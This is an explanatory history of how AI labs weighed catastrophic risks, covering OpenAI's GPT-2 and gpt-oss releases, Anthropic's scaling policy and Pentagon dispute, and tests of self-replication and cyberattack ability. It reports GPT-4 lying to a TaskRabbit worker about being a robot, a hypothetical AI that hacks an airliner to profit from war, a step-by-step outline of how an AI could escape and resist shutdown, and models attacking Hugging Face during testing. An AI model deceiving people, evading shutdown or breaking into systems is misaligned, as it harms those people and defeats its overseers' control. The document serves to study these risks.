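Some people trained their own copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, intended to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a similar model in August, partly to show that they could. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. The copies suggest that secrecy did less damage to science than it might seem, since students could evidently work from the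 published paper. They also show that secrecy gave little protection after the summer.

OpenAI answered that it was practising for more dangerous systems. It had called the decision an experiment from the start and hoped it would serve as a case study, so it did not invent this reason afterwards. By November, others had published larger models, and OpenAI acknowledged that practice was the main reason left for completing the staged release.

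As practice, the staged release had mixed results. OpenAI gained a contract for sharing models, a working detector and some experience of outside testing. It also learned how little labs tell one another, since it mostly failed to find out how far other groups had got in copying GPT-2. But it never practised the hardest part, deciding not to release a model. It said in August that its plans could change if partners reported worrying findings or if people misused the third model, but it didn't say what finding would be bad enough. It also faced little pressure to release GPT-2, because no customers or investors were waiting for it.

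Looking back on the episode in 2024, Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, compared it to financial trading, where a person may be right about what will happen but is still unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison noted that anyone could now train a model like GPT-2 for about $20. Withholding a model therefore gains only time, which is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare.

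### Access without the weights

OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2. In June 2020 the company began offering it only through an interface. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's reply, while the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model, stayed with OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues had suggested this kind of central access in 2018. It lets the company limit how fast anyone uses the model, keep records, close an abuser's account and add safeguards later, which it cannot do once people have downloaded the weights.

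The arrangement also suited OpenAI's business, because customers paid for each use. OpenAI gave the need for income as one of its reasons, along with the cost of running such a large model and the ability to respond to misuse, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decision was due to fear.

Controlled access helped OpenAI notice the harms it had predicted in 2019. In May 2024 it reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its models to write or translate posts and articles. None seemed to have gained a much larger audience from using them. OpenAI was right about fake content, but about five years early, and it overestimated how much easily generated text would help propagandists, who still had to find readers.

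Brundage and colleagues had also described the weaknesses of central access. An outsider may be able to copy a model's abilities by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers. The weights can also leak. In 2022, the British company Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own computers, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Central access also does not stop the company, or a government behind it, from misusing the model. It protects the public from misuse by outsiders but gives the lab more power, and OpenAI's founders had feared Google having such power.

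### OpenAI's return to open weights

After GPT-2, OpenAI published no language model weights for almost six years. On 5 August 2025 it released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. Altman had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, pointing out that nobody can take weights back once they are out.

Before releasing the larger model in 2025, OpenAI tried to misuse it, whereas in 2019 it had mostly watched for other people's misuse after each release. Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained the refusals away themselves. They then trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biological tasks that could help someone make a weapon, and another at breaking into computers.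 Middlebury had done something similar on a much smaller scale by training GPT-2 to write propaganda.

Both versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold through its interface and had judged to be below its "High" danger level in both fields. The biological version was at most slightly more capable than other companies' open models. OpenAI concluded that it could release the weights.

This was a much better test than watching forums, because it measured what a skilled attacker could do, and it was done while OpenAI could still have cancelled the release. But it measured only what OpenAI's researchers could get out of the model in the summer of 2025, and attackers can keep the same weights for years and apply better training methods as they appear. The comparison with other open models has the same flaw as the allowance in Google's safety framework for what competitors have already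 released.

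## Anthropic: biological weapons and rules for when to stop (from 2020)

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president for research, was leaving to start something new with several colleagues. Their new lab was Anthropic. All seven of its founders had worked at OpenAI, including Amodei's sister Daniela and Jack Clark, who had spoken for OpenAI during the release of GPT-2. Amodei had shaped OpenAI's models and, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, had written most of the 2018 Charter that set out its promises.

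### Why they left

OpenAI said in its announcement that the new project would probably focus less on products and more on research, and gave no hint of a quarrel. Amodei explained the departure to Fortune in 2023, saying that while making GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group inside OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give them good values. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he denied that the group had left because of Microsoft's investment or because it objected to selling AI. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to go and carry out your own with people you trust.

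Two books published in 2025 make the departure look less high-minded. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, describes a struggle over who would run the language-model work, which Amodei resisted letting Greg Brockman join. Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei was alarmed to learn what Altman had promised Microsoft, which is hard to reconcile with his denial.

The personal quarrels are compatible with the fear, because anyone who thinks a lab may build AGI has a safety reason to care whether its leader is trustworthy. Brockman and Sutskever had made this point to Musk and Altman in 2017. But the departure is weak evidence of how frightened Anthropic's founders were, because they left one lab that was building ever larger models and started another.

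### The reasoning in "Core Views"

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) is the fullest early account of what the founders feared. They expected AI to improve very fast. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year, and in 2019 several of the future founders had worked out "scaling laws", which showed that performance improved predictably with more computing power and data. They had thought obstacles such as logical reasoning might stop this progress, but several of these had since been overcome.

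They inferred two dangers from this. The first was that a system more capable than its designers might pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and the designers would struggle to notice, just as a chess novice can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second was that fast progress would disrupt jobs and the balance of power between nations, and push companies or governments into a race in which they used systems they could not trust.

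Anthropic says surprisingly little about misuse. It mentions misuse mainly as one of the problems that would remain if AI turned out to be easy to control, and it does not discuss biological weapons, which were Amodei's main subject by the summer.

The founders were unsure how hard it would be to make AI safe. If it proved impossible, they wrote, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn the world. They warned that this worst case might look just like the best one until very powerful systems existed, so a lab should assume it could be in the worst case unless it had good evidence otherwise.

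Anthropic's founders justified building large models by arguing that safety researchers need them. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. The founders acknowledged that a lab that keeps up with the leaders to do this research also helps speed up the race.

Anthropic's handling of its first model suggests that it took this cost seriously. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic used the model for safety research instead of releasing it, even though going first could have brought it customers and fame. This kind of restraint lasts only until a competitor releases its own model, and Anthropic began to offer Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

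In his published notes, *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the document unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives. He objected that founders, investors and employees would all gain enormously from going faster, so a claim that they would resist needed a much longer defence. Anthropic answered with company rules, which the founders had begun to design in 2021.

### The warning to the Senate

On 25 July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help people make biological weapons. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) sorts the risks by date: bias and misinformation had already arrived, while a threat to humanity from autonomous systems was further off and hard to make policy about. He wanted the senators to concentrate on risks two to three years away, which he said had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity", as Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s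 Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported.

The scenario starts with an attacker who lacks knowledge, as does Barak's later account of misuse. Some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised expertise that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and a model that supplied this expertise would give far more people the technical ability to try.

For six months Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts to find out whether models could do this. They found that 2023 models could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that if models kept improving at the same pace and nobody added safeguards, there was a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years.

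He measured the pace by multiplying three trends: the number of chips used to train a model grew two to five times a year, chip speed doubled every one or two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Together they give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. That range is wide, and even a precise figure would not show how much computing power a model needs before it can guide a novice through a hard laboratory procedure.

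Outsiders could not check the study either. The testimony gives no scores or error rates, and Anthropic described its findings only in general terms, offering senators a private briefing. Withholding the details was sensible for this subject, but it left the public to trust a company with an interest in being thought both powerful and careful. Experts had also judged only whether a model's answers were right, without testing whether an untrained person could use them in a laboratory, where much of the skill needed is manual.

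Amodei also gave the senators three reasons for building the technology. He wrote that its benefits would be profound, that adversaries would have it instead if the United States gave it up, and that the best protections against powerful AI often need powerful AI. The second reason resembles the one Altman gave Musk in 2015, though Altman's concern was Google rather than hostile states. But Amodei asked for laws that would require every new model, including his own company's, to pass safety tests before release. He accepted that this might slow AI development substantially.

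### What later tests found

Amodei's two to three years ended between July 2025 and July 2026. By then models were much better at planning. In a small trial described in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

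The best evidence about laboratory work comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5% of the first group completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the second, so the models gave no measurable advantage. The model users did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

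The result counts against the strong version of Amodei's forecast, in which a model supplies everything an untrained person lacks. But only nine people finished the core tasks, four with models and five without, so few that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean models lowered success, to 2.6. The trial also didn't test trained biologists, who already have the manual skills, or the models of 2026. Nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

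The companies' own tests have produced more worrying results, mostly about the help models could give to people who already have resources. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, though admitting to significant uplift is unlikely to help sell it.

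Amodei was therefore probably right that models would acquire much of the specialised knowledge, but nobody has shown that they enable a novice to make a weapon. The fear has spread among AI leaders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in the summer of 2026 that almost all of them, when asked privately for their greatest worry, named an engineered pathogen. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman had just signed an open letter asking for more safeguards against one. Axios also described a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and mass harm by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to prevent it. The survey counted either a million deaths or $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, so the 12% does not measure the chance of a plague alone.

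### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had seen OpenAI turn from a non-profit into a capped-profit company, and they made Anthropic a public benefit corporation instead. But only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, so a board that is free to protect the public still has a strong incentive to please investors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the company addressed this by creating a shareholder with no financial stake in the company.

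The Trust has five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold Class T shares, which have almost no economic value but let them elect and remove some of the directors. An early version appeared in Anthropic's first investment documents in 2021, and the Trust took its present form in 2023. It was to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, depending on how much time had passed and how much money the company had raised, and would elect a majority within four years at the latest.

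Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, including Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. According to Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before electing successors. These three lawyers helped design the Trust, so they know its terms but aren't neutral about its merits. They add that trustees may ask for the information they need, but the company may refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' secrets.

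The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, but only choose directors who might. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's general counsel told anxious investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic about the design, thought it could, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

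A more damaging criticism is that the Trust might have too little power. A large enough majority of shareholders can change or abolish its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experiment and said that the required majority would grow as the Trust gained power. But it did not publish the percentages, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had never shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The Trust matters most in the rare case when safety would cost investors a lot of money, which is also when they would be most willing to vote to remove its powers.

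Anthropic's stock-market flotation in the autumn of 2026 addressed part of this criticism but led to another. Under the prospectus, a single Class F share held by Founder LLC carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The seven founders decide by majority how to vote that share, so any four of them can control it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

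| Who | What they control after the flotation |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of the votes for the other directors and on general matters |
| Ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of those votes |

Outside investors can't outvote the founders on these matters, which protects the company from pressure to hurry. If the founders' votes count towards the majority needed to overrule the Trust, investors can't overrule it alone either, but the founders could do so with enough investors' support. The founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, but they still have a financial interest in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 245 million shares, including some options, for Dario Amodei. At the opening price, they were worth about $27 billion.

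In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever objected to a structure that might leave one man in control of AGI. Anthropic's structure is clearly safer because it divides control between seven founders and five trustees, but the public still has to trust a small group of people who have worked together for years. Leaders at other labs have thought themselves especially suited to their missions, and The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes the prospectus describing Anthropic's founders in the same way, as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

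### Thresholds and the first level-3 safeguards

The Trust decides who sits on Anthropic's board. In September 2023, the company also published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was meant to set rules for when it must stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

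It borrowed its levels from the ones that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a set of protections, and a capability threshold tells the company when to move to the next. One such threshold concerns meaningful help to people with basic technical training who want to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The 2023 version also covered early signs that a model could act and copy itself without human help. The steps are simple:

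1. Anthropic tests a new model for the dangerous ability.
2. If the model is clearly below the threshold, the existing safeguards are enough.
3. If it has reached the threshold, or the tests can't show that it is well below, Anthropic must apply the next level of safeguards.
4. If those safeguards aren't ready, it must not deploy the model and, under the original policy, must stop training it.

The third step puts the burden of proof on the company, and this decided the first real case. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, the company had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed level-3 protection when it released the model in May 2025. It applied the protection as a precaution because it could no longer rule out the need, as it had been able to do for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

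Level 2 had relied on training models to refuse dangerous requests and on guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves. Level 3 had to withstand sophisticated attackers who did not work for a state. Anthropic added programs that monitor conversations live and block answers that could help someone make such a weapon. It also limited how fast data could leave its computers. Because the weights are so large, a thief would then need longer to copy them and would be easier to catch.

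Anthropic handled this better than OpenAI had handled GPT-2. Anthropic had said in advance what finding would be bad enough to stop a release, which OpenAI never did with GPT-2, and Anthropic followed its rule when doing so was expensive. That July, OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risk with ChatGPT agent.

But Anthropic was also changing its rules. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from the time of the launch, accused it of weakening its promises. The 2023 policy, for example, had committed the company to define level 4 before it trained a model that needed level 3, but a later version dropped this commitment. Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also revised its level-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with trusted access who might steal the weights. Each change had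 a defence, since a young company can't foresee what is practical, but together they showed that a threshold doesn't restrain a company that can rewrite it before a launch.

### The end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to stop when safeguards were not ready. Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

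Anthropic (2026) presented the change as a lesson from more than two years of experience. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) summarises its reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be less clear than expected, so tests often could not show whether a model had crossed them. Governments were regulating slowly. The highest levels of protection, which have to keep out well-funded states, were almost impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic therefore separated what it promised to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

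The strongest of these reasons concerns competitors. If Anthropic stops and its rivals don't, labs that Anthropic considers less careful will build the same dangerous models slightly later. Likewise, in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, a leading team can take only as much care as its lead allows. Version 3.0 in effect built that limit into company policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, defended the change in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". He correctly pointed out that it had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. But he conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the company had irrevocably bound itself. That impression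 had helped Anthropic with both recruits and politicians for more than two years.

Critics replied that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping would hurt the company. A company with a long lead loses little by waiting. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, told TIME that the change suggested methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Labs also have to judge their own lead, but they seldom know how far their rivals have got, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. A lab that wants to continue can usually believe that a rival is close behind.

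Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaces the pledge with a requirement for a published safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and provides for outside experts to review some of the reports. This gives outsiders more to examine than the old policy did, and a bad review would embarrass Anthropic, but that is a weaker constraint than a rule. The rules also continued to change, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

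Amodei made a new promise in November, after Anthropic's IPO had raised $81.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. He mentioned no exception for competitors. Read literally, this promise is stronger than the policy Anthropic adopted in February, but it specifies no threshold, test or enforcer.

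### The dispute with the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic published Version 3.0, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, who demanded that the company drop two other limits: its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic was willing to work for the military and had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it had kept these two bans.

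The limit on surveillance addresses the danger that a government could use AI to rule without willing officials. Amodei objected more narrowly to autonomous weapons, saying in a statement that today's models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He allowed that such weapons might one day be needed for defence.

Hegseth had ordered in January that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The label also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies, because military contractors might have to stop using Claude in their government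 work.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that an elected government makes the laws on war and surveillance, and that a supplier that adds its own conditions is putting private judgement above public authority. Officials also feared that a model might refuse an instruction during an operation and get people killed. Anthropic could answer that it was only declining to sell something, and that surveillance law was written before machines could read everything the state collects.

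The government had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public statements (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The first law required Anthropic to have a bad motive. The majority in Washington held that the second did not, so a reasonable concern by the department was enough (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The dissenting judge thought both laws required malice.

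The majority's reasoning creates a problem for any lab that wants to build safeguards. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court counted against Anthropic that it had trained the model, that it could in theory send updates to it, and that Claude had refused some government requests. Other developers also train their models, and any model with safeguards sometimes refuses requests. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point on 20 October when they asked the full court to reconsider. They wrote that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

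Anthropic's fears were evidently real enough for it to give up government business and accept a label that could have driven away other customers. It could afford to do so, and investors valued it at about $1.5 trillion eight months later. Yet in the same week that it kept its limits on what a customer could do with its models, it loosened the scaling policy's limit on what it could build. Lifting the customer limits would have meant taking part in something its founders thought wrong. They had also argued since 2023 that if Anthropic fell behind, the technology would be left to less careful people, and keeping the limit on what it could build might have put it behind.

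On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, and two days later the full court had not decided whether to grant one. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to take the case, because it had reversed three earlier rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

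## Self-replication and attacks on infrastructure: from scenario to test

In some of the disasters that people at the labs described, an AI system attacks critical infrastructure, such as power, water, transport and communications, or replicates autonomously, obtaining money and computers and running copies of itself without human help. In 2000, Bill Joy had worried about technologies that copy themselves, but researchers could not usefully test an AI for this ability until language models could write and run code.

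### Musk's talk to the governors

On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk took questions from American governors at a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, and called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*). John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, asked him what leaders should do about it.

In his answer, Musk tried to explain how a program without a body could be dangerous. It could start a war, he said, with fake news, forged emails and false press releases. He then gave an example, which he stressed was hypothetical. The transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology* has the following steps:

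1. Someone tells an AI to make a portfolio of shares as valuable as possible.
2. The AI buys shares in defence companies and bets against companies that sell to consumers, so a war would make it money.
3. It breaks into an airline's routing computer and sends a passenger plane over a war zone.
4. It sends an anonymous tip that an enemy aircraft is overhead.

Musk was thinking of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. The attack killed all 298 people on board and sharply raised tension between Russia and the European Union. He had told a simpler version of the scenario, without the airliner, in a Werner Herzog documentary that Fortune (2016) covered the year before.

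Altman had warned in 2015 about malicious people using AI to wreck financial markets or air traffic control. Nobody in Musk's story is malicious; the owner of the portfolio wants a good return and has not thought to rule out any way of getting it. The AI starts a war because doing so helps it reach its goal, which is also why Omohundro's chess robot would break into other computers.

That is the strongest part of the story, and the details are weaker. An airline's computer can only propose a route, and pilots and air traffic controllers would probably question a sudden detour over a battlefield. Flight 17 needed no detour, because airlines were still flying over eastern Ukraine. The AI would also have to predict how several governments would react to the crash. A system capable of that could make a great deal of money by ordinary trading, although one with no limit on its goal might still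 seek more.

Musk also told the governors that someone who hacked every self-driving Tesla at once could send them all to Rhode Island as a prank. His defence was a button in each car that no software could override, which would cut the car's link to Tesla's servers. He offered no similarly simple defence against an AI that worked through other people's computers.

Musk instead asked for a federal regulator whose first task would be to "gain insight" into AI before it wrote any rules, GeekWire reported. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, said he still didn't understand what governments could require beyond slowing down. Musk thought that rules would follow once officials knew what was happening, and that companies couldn't slow down alone because a competitor would crush them.

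Musk knew that pressure firsthand. Three days earlier, Sutskever had sent him an estimate of the computing power OpenAI needed, and by September Musk was asking for control of the company they planned to create. He told the governors that, unlike most AI companies, his would not complain about regulation.

### Money, computers, copies and survival

Congress did not create the agency. A small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was among the first to look for the kind of insight Musk meant. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021, after he left OpenAI, and Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, led its team for testing models. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes explained that the team was looking for models that might try to seize power on their own, rather than models that might help a person do harm. She wanted someone to check for this before a dangerous system got access to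 the internet.

An AI would have to do four things to run outside its makers' control. It would have to get money to rent computers. It would have to gain access to those computers, and the companies that rent them out often check who their customers are. It would have to install a working copy of itself on them. And it would have to keep running by paying its bills, repairing its faults and moving to other computers before anyone shut it down.

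An AI agent consists of a language model and a fairly small program that lets the model use tools, so "a copy of itself" can mean a copy of the program alone or of both. Copying the program is easy, but if the copies still rely on a model on the lab's computers, the lab can stop them all by closing an account. To run where the lab can't shut it down, the agent must also copy the model's weights, which labs guard unless they have published them.

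Even an AI that met all four conditions once might not spread. The arithmetic is the same as for Fermi's pile of uranium, which Yudkowsky used to illustrate self-improvement. If each copy starts 0.9 copies on average before somebody shuts it down, one escaped copy leads to about ten in total before they die out. If each starts 1.1, ten copies become more than a thousand after fifty generations. The outcome could therefore depend on small improvements in an AI's ability to earn money or avoid detection, or in how quickly cloud companies close suspicious accounts.

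### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

In 2022 and early 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic gave ARC early access to GPT-4 and Claude. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, starting on a rented server with a little money and an account for using a language model, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop. This test covered the easier kind of copying, in which the agent still depends on somebody else's model.

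ARC broke the problem into smaller tasks. For example, it asked the model to trick a particular person into revealing information, install an open-source language model on a new server, make sensible plans that accounted for its own weaknesses, and hide its traces. It also had the model hire people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit.

In one of these jobs, which became famous, the model messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. When the researchers prompted the model to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

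*AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that a researcher was prompting GPT-4 throughout, and that ARC's fuller account shows "heavy human scaffolding". The exchange is good evidence that the model could produce a suitable lie when a task called for one. It doesn't show that the model wanted to escape, though many people took it as a story about a machine deceiving its way out of a laboratory.

ARC, which OpenAI had invited to test GPT-4, found the model ineffective at replicating itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. But OpenAI listed serious limits to this finding. ARC could not train the model further for these tasks (fine-tuning), which might have improved its results. ARC also did not have the version that OpenAI released, which could work with longer texts and was better at solving some problems. Lacking these abilities had held back the versions ARC tested. OpenAI wrote that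 ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge these abilities reliably, but it released GPT-4 in March 2023 without that further testing.

ARC's testing team later became a separate organisation, METR, and published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four agents from language models and tools and gave them twelve tasks related to replication. The agents could complete only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones, and people sometimes had to step in.

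Kinniment and colleagues warned that, without tests during training, the failure of these agents could not rule out success by the next generation, trained with perhaps a hundred times as much effective computing power. Their study also gave later researchers a list of separate abilities to measure, so that they could see a model's progress before it managed the whole chain.

### From zero to 60%

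Scores stayed low for a while. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of OpenAI's replication tasks, although it completed some of the steps. One task was to load an open-source model onto a cloud account that the testers had provided, so GPT-4o did not have to obtain money or a computer.

By 2025 models could do much more. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, created RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups, each covering a skill needed for replication. *RepliBench* reports that the best of five models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 groups, and on 9 when the researchers used only the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves and copy a model's weights out of a weakly protected system, but they had trouble passing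 identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running.

A task counts as solved in these scores if any of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeded on 7% of its attempts would score just over 50%. This is a fair measure for a thief who can try ten times unnoticed, but it is too generous for an agent that gives itself away the first time it fails.

In December 2025 the institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But the institute thought models were still unlikely to replicate in the real world, because they struggled to get into new computers and keep their access. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate spontaneously.

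A score of 60% on separate skills also does not mean a 60% chance of escape. A system with a 60% chance of meeting each of the four conditions would meet all four only about 13% of the time, if the chances were independent. In practice the weakest skill matters most, since an agent that cannot keep a server running gains little from copying files well. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* page adds that a model that passed every test might still be unable to replicate from start to finish, because the tests cover the parts separately and use simulated services.

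### Simulated attacks and the "Critical" rating

The institute also tested whether models could carry out a long cyberattack from start to finish. It ran seven language models on two custom-built cyber ranges, which are imitation networks that testers can attack safely. One imitated a company's network, and the other imitated an industrial control system, the kind that runs a power station or a water plant. A successful attack took 32 steps on the company network and seven on the control system.

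On the company network, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed fewer than two of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed nearly ten with the same amount of computing. That April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts. The seven models had done much worse on the industrial system, where even the best completed fewer than two of the seven steps on average. The industrial test is the closest to the fear about infrastructure, but its result was out of date by the summer. In May the AI Security Institute wrote that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends for cyber tasks.

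A complete attack on a simulated network doesn't show that a model could do the same to a real bank or power company. Designers of simulated networks make sure that there is a way through them. The institute's simulated company network had no staff looking for intruders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. Real attackers often fail because somebody notices them, changes the passwords and disconnects the compromised machine.

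A simulation can also make a model look weaker than it is. Testers limit how long the model runs and how much computing power it uses, while a real attacker can buy more. Testers also usually run one agent at a time.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cyber risk as a precaution, and on 1 September it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the next level, "Critical". Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

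OpenAI began to release Astra two days later. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and announcing it brought the company some attention. But OpenAI also had to restrict its newest product, which makes the rating more credible than a warning with no consequences for the company. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI set no equivalent levels for self-replication and listed it only as a subject for research.

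### The attack on Hugging Face

By the time OpenAI gave Astra this rating, its models had already attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a known flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another.

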